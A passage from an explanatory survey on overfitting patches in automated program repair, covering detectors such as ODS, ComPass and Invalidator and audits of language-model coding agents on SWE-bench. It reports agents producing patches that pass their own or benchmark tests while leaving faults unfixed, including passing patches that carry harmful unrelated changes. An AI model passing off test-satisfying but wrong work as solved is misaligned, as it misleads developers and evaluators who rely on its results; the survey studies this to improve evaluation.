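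Nafis ran into the limit while working on an archive of 55,466 candidate patches for Defects4J faults. Three rounds of testing took 34.7 hours of computing time and left one comparison between two selection rules undecided, because the figure was zero. A fourth experiment settled the comparison in 0.8 hours by confirming patches instead of refuting them. It reran patches that the archive listed as failing even though they matched the developers' fix except for details such as local names. If a patch did not fail again, Nafis withdrew the recorded failure and counted the patch as correct.

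Recorded failures can also be wrong on a larger scale. Language models often reproduce the developers' fix exactly, and if that fix lies entirely within the method being replaced, the copy should pass. In the same archive, 10.7 percent of such copies are recorded as failures. For faults where both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA, a model adapted for repair, produced copies, the archive lists 33.5 percent of GPT-4's copies as failing but only 2.5 percent of RepairLLaMA's. Comparing the two models using these records would put GPT-4 at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to its patches.

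## Detecting overfitting from the patch itself, and whether detectors help

PATCH-SIM could not distinguish two patches for the median program, one ending in "return c" and the other in "return 1". A reader can see that the second is odd, because there is no reason for a median function to return 1. Several detectors try to use this kind of evidence. They judge a patch mainly by its code, and most need neither new inputs nor expected outputs.

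### Rules, similarity and naturalness

The simplest detectors are lists of forbidden edits, known as anti-patterns. One list, published in 2016, has seven entries, including deleting a control statement such as an "if" and adding an early exit from a function. These detectors check only the edit and use no training data. They are based on the assumption that a correct patch leaves the program's control flow in place, so they reject many of Kali's patches, even when deletion is the right repair.

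Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention* (a different group from Opad's developers), show that the rules can reject correct patches and accept wrong ones. One correct patch replaced half of a condition with "false", so the branch never ran, and the rules rejected it for removing a control statement. They accepted a wrong patch in a charting library. The original line computed the size of a chart's bottom margin, and the patch used the chart's full height instead. The patch changed only one method call, and no rule covers that.

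Other detectors score how similar the patched code is to the original. Three repair tools, S3, ssFix and CapGen, use such scores to rank their own patches, on the assumption that a correct patch changes little. The scores depend on how a patch is written as well as on what it does. Replacing a condition with "false" has the same effect as deleting the whole block under it, but in one of Yang and colleagues' examples, S3 counted 6 changes to the program's structure for the replacement and 51 for the deletion.

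Naturalness scores come from a language model trained on code. The model reads the patched code and gives each token (a word or symbol) a probability, based on what surrounds it. The score is

sum entropy = −Σ log p(token)

A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so code gets a high score when the model gives its tokens low probabilities. The assumption is that correct patches look like the code people usually write.

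### Classifiers that learn from labeled patches

ODS (Overfitting Detection System) describes each patch by 202 hand-designed features, such as whether a changed variable is local or whether the patch moves code. It then sorts patches using a set of decision trees, which apply a series of tests to those features and are trained on 10,302 labeled patches. ODS relies on new correct patches resembling earlier correct ones in these features.

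Later classifiers use features learned by a neural network. Tian and colleagues (2020) used BERT, a language model pre-trained on ordinary text, to turn the faulty code and the patched code into vectors (lists of numbers), and trained a simple classifier on the vectors of labeled patches. They expected correct patches to lie closer to the faulty code than overfitting patches do, which is another form of the similarity assumption.

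BERT's vectors can change a lot when somebody merely renames a variable. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *ComPass*, try to correct this with contrastive learning, a way of training a model to give similar vectors to things that mean the same. They collected 485,106 pieces of code and applied 18 rewriting rules that preserve behavior, such as renaming a local variable or turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop. BERT then trained on the original pieces and their rewritten versions, with this loss to minimize:

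loss = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the vectors of a piece of code and its rewritten version, and each s⁻ is the original's similarity to an unrelated piece. If there are two unrelated pieces and all three similarities are 0.5, the loss is log 3, or about 1.10. If training raises s⁺ to 0.9 and lowers the other two to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.64. This step requires no labeled patches. Zhang and colleagues then trained BERT and a small classifier together on 2,274 labeled patches and rewritten copies of them.

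One of the patches that ComPass got wrong shows the path from patch to verdict. A Java method that converts text to numbers returned nothing when the text began with two minus signs, although it should have thrown an exception. The repair tool Arja-e replaced that branch with one that throws an exception if the text is missing altogether. No input can reach the new branch, because an earlier line already deals with missing text. ComPass processes such a patch in three steps:

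1. BERT reads the faulty code and the patched code separately, up to 512 tokens of each, and produces a vector of 768 numbers for each.
2. ComPass combines the two vectors in several ways. It places them side by side, adds, subtracts and multiplies them, and computes how similar they are. Subtraction turned out to matter most for accuracy, presumably because it isolates what the patch changed.
3. The classifier turns the result into two probabilities, one for "correct" and one for "overfitting", and the larger one decides.

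ComPass labeled this patch correct. The patch adds a check for missing text, which looks like an ordinary fix. Seeing that the check does nothing requires knowing how the method called in the earlier line handles missing text.

ComPass classified 88 percent of the 2,274 patches correctly. Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, now an old model, which got 62 percent right. That comparison is weak evidence of how well language models judge patches, because GPT-3.5 had to return a value named "is_overfitting" that the prompt defined backwards, with 0 for an overfitting patch and 1 for a genuine fix.

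### Invalidator's invariants

Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues (2023), in *Invalidator*, combine a classifier with information from running the program. Invalidator runs the existing tests and uses a tool called Daikon to infer likely invariants, which are conditions that held in every observed run (ClearView learned similar conditions from normal use). It does this for the faulty program, the patched program and the developers' fixed version. It then builds two sets:

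- The correct specification contains the invariants that hold in the passing tests of both the faulty program and the developers' version.
- The error specification contains the invariants that hold in the failing tests of the faulty program but not in those of the developers' version.

Invalidator rejects a patch if the patched program is missing even one invariant from the correct specification or keeps even one from the error specification. Otherwise, a classifier compares the patched code with the faulty code and with the developers' code, using vectors from CodeBERT, a BERT-like model trained on code. It rejects the patch if the estimated probability of overfitting is above 0.975.

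Le-Cong and colleagues give the example of an optimization method that could loop forever. The developers made the loop stop once the method had converged, while Kali inserted a return that ended the loop after the first iteration. Daikon found that the iteration counter was larger after the call than before it in both the faulty program and the developers' version, but larger by exactly one in Kali's version. Invalidator therefore counts the original invariant as missing from Kali's version and rejects the patch.

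Invalidator is right to reject Kali's patch, but its rule is imprecise. Kali's version makes the counter grow by exactly one, which still satisfies the original invariant that the counter grows. Invalidator rejects the patch because the new invariant is not equivalent to the original, so it could also reject a correct patch that made a program's behavior more regular.

On the 139 patches from Xiong and colleagues' study, Invalidator rejected 86 of 109 overfitting patches and 3 of 30 correct ones. Much of this performance depends on having the developers' fix. The classifier on its own caught 74 of the 109 overfitting patches with that fix for comparison and 36 without it. Like RGT, the published version of Invalidator is therefore a tool for researchers.

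### Where the labels come from

Repair tools produce few correct patches, so researchers often add fixes by human developers to the training data. In the data for ODS, all the correct patches came from developers and all the overfitting ones from tools. In ComPass's data, developers wrote 965 of the 1,169 correct patches, and tools generated all 1,105 overfitting ones.

A classifier could do well on such data by recognizing who wrote a patch. On ComPass's data, a rule that calls every developer's patch correct and every tool's patch overfitting would be right 91 percent of the time, slightly more often than ComPass. We therefore can't tell from ComPass's accuracy whether it relies on authorship. Yang and colleagues found that ODS rejected more than 40 percent of developers' fixes, so it, at least, did not simply learn to accept human code.

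The labels on the tools' patches come from people, usually researchers who compare each patch with the developers' fix. Zhang and colleagues took their labels from earlier datasets and so inherited any mistakes. RGT had already exposed ten mislabeled patches in one collection. Yang and colleagues had two people label each patch independently and a third help settle disagreements.

In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2019) examined how far people agree on such labels. They asked 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches and collected five judgments on each. All five agreed on 118 patches, or 62 percent. If dissent were spread evenly over the patches, a rate of only 9 percent per judgment would produce that result, and a majority of five would rarely be wrong. But dissent is probably concentrated on the hard patches, where a detector would be most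 useful. Le-Cong and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that human judgment, though expensive, is still more effective than automatically generated tests.

### Rechecking nine detectors on new patches

Most of the datasets behind these detectors hold only the first one or few patches that each tool found. To get a fuller sample of patches that pass the tests, Yang and colleagues used PraPR, a Java repair tool that makes one-line changes and is fast enough to try every patch in its search space. It produced 1,988 plausible patches for Defects4J faults, and the labelers judged 83 (about 4 percent) correct.

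They tested nine detectors on these patches: anti-patterns, the three similarity scores, naturalness, ODS, the BERT classifier, and two that run the program, Opad and PATCH-SIM. The table gives the results for five of them on the older faults in Defects4J, next to their results on earlier patches.

| Detector | Overfitting patches rejected, earlier data | Overfitting patches rejected, PraPR | Correct patches kept, earlier data | Correct patches kept, PraPR |
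|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-patterns | 33% | 14% | 85% | 79% |
| ODS | 95% | 82% | 73% | 30% |
| BERT classifier | 78% | 78% | 53% | 64% |
| Opad (with Randoop) | 10% | 19% | 100% | 74% |
| PATCH-SIM | 39% | 43% | 78% | 70% |

(The PraPR columns include at most 47 correct patches, and only ten for PATCH-SIM, so the last column is imprecise.)

ODS's performance fell the most on these PraPR patches. It accepted 243, of which only 14 (6 percent) were correct, slightly better than the 3.5 percent among all the patches it examined. Yang and colleagues explain that PraPR often swaps one variable, constant or method for another of the same type, which leaves most of ODS's 202 features unchanged. For one fault in the charting library, PraPR found 103 patches and ODS accepted 23, though only two were correct. Eleven of the 23 only replaced the same method call with a different one.

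The BERT classifier still performed well on these faults. But on faults from projects added in a later version of Defects4J, it rejected 66 percent of the overfitting patches and kept 53 percent of the correct ones, so it seems to work less well on unfamiliar code. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar drop with ComPass, whose accuracy fell to 81 percent when they trained the classifier on other projects' patches and tested it on patches from the charting library. Even that test was probably too easy, because the unlabeled code for the contrastive step came from the same Defects4J projects.

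Yang and colleagues also ran some detectors on the developers' own fixes, which count as correct by definition. PATCH-SIM rejected 65 of 175, or 37 percent, far more than the 8 percent that Xiong and colleagues had reported. Opad rejected 14 percent or 21 percent, depending on which tool generated its tests.

The similarity scores failed because they depend on correct patches being closer to the original code than overfitting ones. That was true in the earlier data, but among PraPR's patches, ssFix and CapGen scored the overfitting ones as slightly closer on average, although the difference was not statistically significant. Since every PraPR patch changes a single line, a preference for small changes does little to distinguish correct patches from overfitting ones.

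The similarity scores failed most clearly at ranking, where they did worse than a random order. For faults with both correct and overfitting patches, PraPR had found 9.6 patches on average, and the similarity scores put the first correct patch at an average position between 6.3 and 7.2. A random order would put it at 5.3 or earlier on average, because its expected position among N patches is (N + 1)/2 if one is correct and lower if more are. Naturalness did better, with an average position of 4.1, but whether that beats a random order depends on how many faults had more than one correct patch.

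### Why accuracy misleads

A detector that rejected all 1,988 of PraPR's patches would be 96 percent accurate, because 1,905 of them are wrong, but it would be useless. Even a good detector can accept mostly wrong patches from such a set. ComPass rejected about 89 percent of the overfitting patches in its own test data and kept about 88 percent of the correct ones. If those rates held for PraPR's patches, it would accept 73 correct patches and about 215 overfitting ones, so about three out of four accepted patches would be wrong. This problem doesn't show up in ComPass's own test data because about half of the patches there are correct.

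Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, therefore looked for sets of patches with realistic proportions of correct and overfitting patches. They found two for Defects4J faults. One has 819 patches, 129 of them correct, from ten older repair tools, each of which was given eight hours. The other has 170 patches, 63 of them correct, from RepairLLaMA.

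Williams and colleagues chose six detectors, but one crashed on more than half of the larger set, so their main comparison covers five. Two are learned classifiers, one by Tian and colleagues and one called LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses a language model. A third scores naturalness. The other two, Invalidator and FIXCHECK, run the program. They say they left out tools that need the developers' fix, but they don't explain why they made an exception for Invalidator.

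LLM4PatchCorrect was the most accurate on the larger set, at 80 percent, but rejecting every patch would have scored 84 percent. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure. It averages the share of correct patches kept and the share of overfitting patches rejected, so rejecting everything scores 50 percent. LLM4PatchCorrect scored 66 percent, keeping 45 percent of the correct patches and rejecting 87 percent of the overfitting ones. Of the patches it accepted, 40 percent were correct, compared with 16 percent of the whole set, so it did better than picking patches at random.

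### Comparing detectors with random selection

A developer usually needs only one correct patch and wants to read as few wrong ones as possible on the way to it. Williams and colleagues compared the detectors by this standard with a developer who picks patches at random. If K of N patches are correct and the developer inspects n of them, the chance of seeing at least one correct patch is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

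where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten patches of which two are correct, there are C(10, 2) = 45 ways to choose two patches and C(8, 2) = 28 ways to choose two wrong ones. Inspecting two patches therefore finds a correct one with probability 1 − 28/45, or about 38 percent. The developer has to inspect six for a chance of at least 85 percent and eight for at least 95 percent.

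Williams and colleagues calculated the number of inspections for a detector as the number of overfitting patches it accepted, plus one. For example, a detector that accepts the correct patches and three overfitting ones requires four inspections. A detector that rejects every correct patch for a fault has failed on that fault.

They report that random selection did better than the detectors in 71 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the detector. These figures use the 95 percent standard, count ties as wins for random selection, and cover the 45 faults for which the older tools had found a correct patch. For 16 of those faults, every patch was correct, so one random pick was enough and no detector could improve on it. The table separates these cases, using Williams and colleagues' results for each fault.

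| Detector | Random selection at least as good, of 45 faults | Detector better, of the other 29 | Tie | Random selection better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 32 (71%) | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | 34 (76%) | 11 | 3 | 15 |
| Invalidator | 37 (82%) | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Tian and colleagues' classifier | 38 (84%) | 7 | 1 | 21 |
| FIXCHECK | 43 (96%) | 2 | 8 | 19 |

On the 29 faults where a detector could have helped, the naturalness score won more often than it lost, while the other four detectors lost more often than they won.

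The scoring is also slightly biased against the detectors. It assumes that the developer reads every wrong patch a detector accepted before reaching a correct one, but random selection has to find a correct patch only 95 percent of the time. In the example with ten patches, a detector that accepted all ten would score nine inspections, while random selection would score eight on the same list.

Even so, the results are poor for tools meant to save developers work. At the 95 percent standard, random selection required a median of three inspections, and no detector had a lower median. The two learned classifiers did badly mostly because they rejected every correct patch for many of the 45 faults, 21 for LLM4PatchCorrect and 29 for Tian and colleagues' classifier. A developer who trusted them would have concluded that the repair tools had found no fix for those faults. Invalidator did this for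 only one fault, but it accepted 65 percent of the overfitting patches.

### When a detector is worth using

Detectors help most when the list of patches is long and correct patches are rare. For one fault in a mathematics library, the repair tools had found one correct patch and 47 wrong ones. A developer picking at random would need 46 inspections to be 95 percent sure of finding the correct patch. The naturalness score reduced this to eight inspections, and Invalidator reduced it to one. For another fault in that library, with three correct patches among 100, the naturalness score did worse than random selection, requiring 96 inspections instead of 63. Most lists are short, however. For more than half of the faults in each set, a developer who inspected at most three random patches had an 85 percent chance of finding a correct one.

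The comparison also leaves out the 47 faults for which the older tools found only wrong patches. With random selection, the developer would read every patch for these faults without finding a correct one. A detector that rejected all of those patches would save that effort, and the learned classifiers are good at rejecting wrong patches.

The learned detectors are also fast. On the larger set, Tian and colleagues' classifier took about 0.9 seconds per patch, and the naturalness score and LLM4PatchCorrect took seven to eight seconds. FIXCHECK took 70 seconds and Invalidator more than three minutes. Williams and colleagues suggest combining learned detectors, which reject more wrong patches, with detectors that run the program, which keep more correct ones, but they did not test a combination.

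The formula for random selection also assumes that the developer recognizes a correct patch on sight, but the professionals in Le, Bao and colleagues' study did not always agree on which patches were correct.

On RepairLLaMA's patches, none of the five detectors did significantly better than chance by a measure that accounts for both kinds of error. The naturalness score kept 79 percent of the correct patches but rejected only 23 percent of the overfitting ones. Williams and colleagues suspect this is because patches written by language models tend to look more natural than those of older tools, so wrong ones pass easily.

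## Overfitting in language-model coding agents

Language models also write overfitting patches, often guided by tests they wrote themselves. GenProg used tests supplied by people and could not change them. A coding agent on SWE-bench starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) and usually writes its own test for it. If the agent misreads the issue, the patch and the test can both contain the same mistake.

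Suppose a user reports that a shop's program ignores a discount of 10 on a $50 order. The user means 10 percent, but the agent takes it to mean 10 dollars and writes a test that expects a price of $40. The faulty program fails the test because it charges $50. The agent then subtracts 10 from the price, and the test passes. Running the test again won't reveal the mistake, and a correct patch, which would charge $45, would fail it.

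Tests already in the repository can catch other errors, but only if the agent runs them. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) points out that SWE-agent, a widely used system, leaves the choice of tests to the model, so a patch may break something the model never checked.

SWE-bench hides the developers' tests for the fix until the agent submits its patch. A patch can pass the agent's own tests but fail the developers' tests, or pass both and still be wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) caution in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that older findings about repair tools may not apply to SWE-bench, because those tools had access to the tests used to evaluate them. A wrong patch that passes the hidden tests still meets the earlier definition of an overfitting patch, which does not depend on how the patch was produced.

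### Patches that pass the agent's own tests

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how often patches that pass a generated test fail the held-out tests. For each of 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they used Agentless to write a patch and e-Otter++ to write a test based on the issue. Both tools used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one set of runs and GPT-4o in the other, both of which newer models have since replaced. The held-out tests were the developers' tests for the fix and the existing tests that should still pass.

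If a patch failed its generated test, a refinement loop started. The model received the test, its execution logs and the functions the patch had changed, and could revise either the code or the test. The loop stopped once the test failed on the old code and passed on the new code, or after 15 rounds.

| Model | Stage | Patches that passed the generated test | Of these, failed held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
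| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before refinement | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After refinement | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | Before refinement | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After refinement | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

The loop worked only on patches that had failed, so it could add passing patches but not remove any. It added 22 for each model. The share of wrong patches rose because most of the additions were wrong, 14 of 22 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 13 of 22 for GPT-4o.

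The added patches were probably worse for several reasons. The model had already failed once on these tasks, so they were probably harder. It also had up to 15 rounds to satisfy a single test, and each round was another chance to find a wrong patch that passed. Such patches usually outnumber correct ones when the test is weak. Some of the generated tests may also have been wrong, so that only a wrong patch could pass them. Ahmed and colleagues did not separate faults in the patches from faults in the tests.

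Refinement solved some additional tasks, but fewer than the table suggests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eight of the 22 added patches passed the developers' held-out tests. One of those eight tasks already had a patch that passed them before refinement, and refinement broke two other patches that had been correct. The net gain was five tasks out of 449.

One of the tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its administration pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotation marks where JSON requires double ones. The generated test checked one ordinary value. After refinement, the patch converted each value to JSON and, if the conversion failed, displayed the placeholder for an empty field. This passed the generated test, but the developers' tests also included a value that JSON can't represent. The page was supposed to show that value in Python's notation,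 and the refined patch showed the placeholder instead.

Ahmed and colleagues then hid the generated test from the model and told it only whether the patch had passed. They also removed other hints, such as which line was probably at fault. Refinement now added 14 passing patches for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eight of them wrong, and 16 for GPT-4o, 11 of them wrong. These numbers are too small to show whether hiding the test reduced the share of wrong patches, but a pass-or-fail result was enough for both models to produce patches that overfit.

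The models rarely changed the test instead of the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed only the code in 18 of the 22 successful refinements with the test visible, and GPT-4o did so in 16. So if the test contained the misreading, most revisions moved the code toward that misreading.

Better tests reduced the problem considerably. When Ahmed and colleagues gave the models the developers' tests during refinement, only 13 of 223 passing patches with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22 of 194 with GPT-4o were wrong. The wrong patches passed the tests for the fix but broke existing behavior. However, real issues seldom come with such tests.

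Two other studies, both described by Wu and colleagues, suggest that generated tests are a poor way to judge patches. In an experiment with SWT-Bench, a benchmark for writing tests from issues, researchers used generated tests to filter candidate patches. Of the patches that remained, 47.8 percent passed the benchmark's official tests, but the filter had discarded four fifths of the patches that would have passed them.

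The other study, SWEPatchTest, checked generated tests against 82,579 candidate patches for 619 tasks. In the best configuration, the tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' version for 59 percent of the tasks. For only 9 percent, they also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every sampled wrong one. This standard is strict, since one misjudged patch counts against the whole task, and the official tests used to label the patches can be wrong. Still, the gap between 59 and 9 percent shows that a test can expose the original fault but be of little use for telling correct patches from wrong ones.

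### Wrong patches that pass the benchmark

An early manual audit of GPT-4's patches, cited in *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), lowered the model's SWE-bench score from 12.47 to 3.97 percent. The audit covered a single tool on the full benchmark, which has many poorly specified tasks, so Wang, Pradel and Liu studied SWE-bench Verified, the subset that people had checked. They examined 877 passing patches from three agent systems: CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. These systems date from early 2025 or before, and stronger ones have replaced them.

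SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed as part of their fix. When Wang, Pradel and Liu ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8 percent) failed at least one test that passes with the developers' fix. One CodeStory patch changed how Django encodes session data, so an existing function could no longer decode it. A test covered that function, but it was in a file that SWE-bench didn't run. Tests like this one were already in the repository, so the agent could have run them.

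The researchers built PatchDiff, a differential testing tool, to look for errors that no existing test covers. PatchDiff finds functions that the patches affect and prompts GPT-4o-mini to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It reports a difference only if the test passes all 20 times on one version and fails at least once in 20 runs on the other. It found differences from the developers' fix in 260 of the 877 patches, and 215 of these had passed all the developers' tests.

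One difference resembles the deletions that GenProg produced. SymPy, a mathematics library, has a check that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. When a user switched off automatic evaluation, the check also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2). The developers corrected the check, but CodeStory's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error without fixing its cause, and SymPy then accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

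The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect, four correct and 51 uncertain. Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 caused regressions in code unrelated to the issue, six were incomplete fixes, three contained harmful changes unrelated to the fix, and two had plain coding errors.

The uncertain cases mostly concerned details missing from the issue. In one, users could not save figures from the plotting library Matplotlib because each figure includes a canvas, which can't be stored in a file. CodeStory's patch left the canvas out, so a reloaded figure had none, while the developers' patch kept it accessible. The issue's author did not say which behavior they wanted.

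Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that about 11 percent of the 877 patches are incorrect, which would lower the three systems' scores by about six percentage points. The estimate assumes that the 77 patches are representative of the 260, and it counts every uncertain patch as correct. If all the uncertain patches were incorrect, the same calculation would give about 31 percent. Neither figure includes errors that both checks missed in the 594 patches.

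Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found that SWE-bench also recorded some test results incorrectly. The benchmark extracts the name and result of each test from a text log. Some Django tests print their name on one line and a description with the result on the next, and the software recorded the description as the name. After correcting this and similar faults, the researchers found 64 patches in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified that the benchmark had wrongly recorded as passing. The PHP harness in the GenProg experiments also recorded failed tests as passes.

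They also used GPT-4o to write additional tests, ran them on the developers' version and on each patched program, and reviewed by hand every case where the results differed. One task was to make seaborn, a charting library, handle missing values when it fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. The benchmark's test had values missing from both the x and y lists. A patch from IBM's SWE-1.0 agent removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the test but failed when only x had a missing value.

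The new tests revealed weak test suites for 36 tasks across the two subsets. Of the patches that had passed, 170 of 599 (28 percent) were wrong for the 23 weak tasks in Lite, and 92 of 584 (16 percent) were wrong for the 26 in Verified. These shares apply only to tasks with known weaknesses. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports a much smaller effect on overall scores, with the weak tasks inflating agents' performance by 2.3 percent on Verified and 1.6 percent on Lite.

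*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, searched harder for overfitting and found more. It strengthened the test suites of SWE-bench Verified in two steps. The first step generated tests for code related to the fix that the existing tests did not reach. The second created deliberately wrong patches that still passed, then added tests to expose them. This tests for overfitting directly, because the new tests target the kinds of mistake that the old suite allows.

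The method strengthened the suites for about half of the 500 tasks. The researchers then reran passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, and the new suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041, just under 20 percent. The top agent fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent and from first to fifth place. These agents were stronger than the ones in the PatchDiff study, so better models had not eliminated the problem. But we can't tell from the audits whether it grew or shrank, because the tests changed along with the agents.

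### Tests that reject correct patches

A stricter suite can also reject correct patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that depended on particular details of the developers' fix, so they could reject a correct patch that differed in those details. They revised or removed those tests before reporting their results. Finding them in 53 tasks shows how easily such tests arise when their expected outputs come from a reference patch. Some of the 2,184 rejected patches could still be correct if the inspection missed other tests of this kind.

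The developers' own tests can have the same fault. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 professional developers check SWE-bench tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions, which led to the 500-task SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those tasks, chosen because models solved them inconsistently across repeated runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. Wu and colleagues report that the audit found some tests that required a particular implementation and others that checked for features absent from the issue description.

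The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. That share can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had selected tasks that models often failed, and unfair tests are one cause of failure. But it means that at least about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 percent, are flawed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that between 5 and 10 percent were flawed.

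A test that accepts only the developers' exact implementation also favors a model that has seen their fix in its training data. Overfitting and contamination are separate problems, but here they distort the scores in the same direction. OpenAI also warned about contamination and recommended the benchmark SWE-bench Pro instead.

SWE-bench Pro adds a list of requirements and interfaces to each issue, so that an agent doesn't have to guess the names and formats that the tests expect. This should make the tests fairer, but real issues rarely include such a list, so a score measures how well an agent follows a completed specification more than how well it interprets an ordinary bug report. SWE-bench Pro acknowledges that its tests can still reject valid solutions, and they can also accept incorrect ones.

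### What maintainers accept

A project's maintainers can judge a patch without relying on the project's tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model wrote each patch.

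The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' original fixes and accepted only 68 percent, although the projects had merged all 47. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this baseline. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' passing patches. The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score across the five models.

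Some patches were rejected because they did not solve the issue or broke something else, but others were rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the rejections do not mean that half of the patches were incorrect. METR also found that Claude 4 Opus had only a few more accepted patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but many more whose only problem was code quality, which is progress that a single test score can't show.

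The agents also worked under harder conditions than usual, because they had one attempt at each task, while a human developer can usually revise a patch after a review. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 repositories, and newer models than Claude 4.5 Sonnet now exist.

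METR also checked whether the benchmark had rejected correct patches. Maintainers looked at 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may reflect the very different samples. OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, while METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and neither sample was random.

Maintainers may reject agents' patches partly because of their size. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared passing patches from 28 systems on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' fixes, and found that the median system's patches changed more than twice as much code. GenProg's patches, by contrast, were shorter than the developers' fixes because most of them only deleted code. A reviewer can notice fairly quickly that a three-line deletion removes a feature, but a harmful change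 is harder to find in a long patch. In the PatchDiff study, eight of the 22 incorrect patches were wrong because of extra changes that the developers had not made.

Luo and colleagues trained a small model to shorten finished patches. For four repair systems, it reduced the average amount of changed code from 242 percent above the developers' fixes to 4 percent above. The number of solved tasks stayed the same or rose, by as many as 42, which means much of the extra code was not needed to pass the tests. It is less clear whether the shorter patches are more often correct, because Luo and colleagues evaluated them with the same benchmark tests, and Smith and colleagues found that shortening GenProg's patches did not reduce overfitting.

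Maintainers can also accept patches that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines fixes by coding agents for slow code in real projects. Maintainers merged 41 percent of the agents' fixes and 80 percent of those written by people. But when the researchers measured 30 of the merged agent fixes, only 18 delivered the required improvement, and nine gave no significant gain or made the program slower. Tests came with 28 of the fixes, but in 17 cases they also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown the maintainers whether the fix had worked.

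### Visible and held-out checks

A test result is stronger evidence about a patch if the test wasn't used to produce the patch. Wu and colleagues build their evidence framework, dated November 2026, around this distinction and list five things to record about any verdict on a patch. The table shows all five for the refinement experiment.

| What to record | In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues |
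|---|---|
| Where the tests came from, and what the repair system learned from them | A model wrote tests from the issue, and they guided the revisions. The developers' tests for the fix stayed hidden. |
| Which behavior the tests cover | The generated tests covered the reported fault. The held-out tests covered the fault and existing behavior. |
| What determined the right output | For the generated tests, the model's reading of the issue. For the held-out tests, the developers' expectations. |
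| How the tests ran | In prepared software environments, to limit unreliable results. |
| How doubtful cases were settled | A failed held-out test counted as a wrong patch, without further review. |

The test in the refinement experiment was not held out, even though its code was hidden, because the model was told after each round whether the patch had passed. Tests are also not held out when an agent writes ten patches and submits the one that passes the most tests. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many candidates an agent tried and how often it received test results.

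Overfitting can affect an agent's design as well as individual patches. If a company tries many versions of an agent on SWE-bench Verified and keeps the one with the highest score, the hidden tests have influenced the design even though no version saw them. The final score is therefore likely to be somewhat too high.

A hidden test can still lack independence in other ways. If the same model writes the patch and a held-out test, it may misread the issue both times, as in the discount example. A developer's test may have been in the model's training data. Wu and colleagues want evaluators to record these facts separately, because a single label such as "independently validated" would hide them. Their framework is a set of descriptions with no overall score, and nobody has yet tested whether different evaluators would fill it in the same way.

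Many of the held-out checks in these audits are unavailable when an agent is working on a new issue, because PatchDiff, UTBoost and SWE-ABS, like RGT, need the developers' fix. A project can instead reserve some tests that the agent never runs, have someone write tests from the requirements without seeing the patch, or ask a maintainer to review the patch. If the agent revises its patch because a reserved test failed, that test is no longer held out. It can stay in the test suite to catch later regressions, but the project needs a new one to judge the revised patch.

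## What a passing patch shows about the cause of a fault

When a fix works, people tend to conclude that whoever made it understood the problem. This runs together three different claims:

- The failing test now passes.
- The fault is gone.
- The repairer's account of the fault was right.

Running the test shows only whether the patched program passes it. The "return 1" patch for the median program makes the failing test pass, but the program still returns the wrong answer for almost every other input with b < c < a.

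A repairer can also remove a fault while being wrong about what it was. Suppose the student who rewrote the median function left out its equality checks because they thought the checks caused the failure. The new function would be correct, but the student's explanation would be wrong, because the checks were harmless. The old function failed because it had no condition for b < c < a, which the rewrite happened to cover. GenProg and Kali produced a few correct patches without forming any explanation of the fault.

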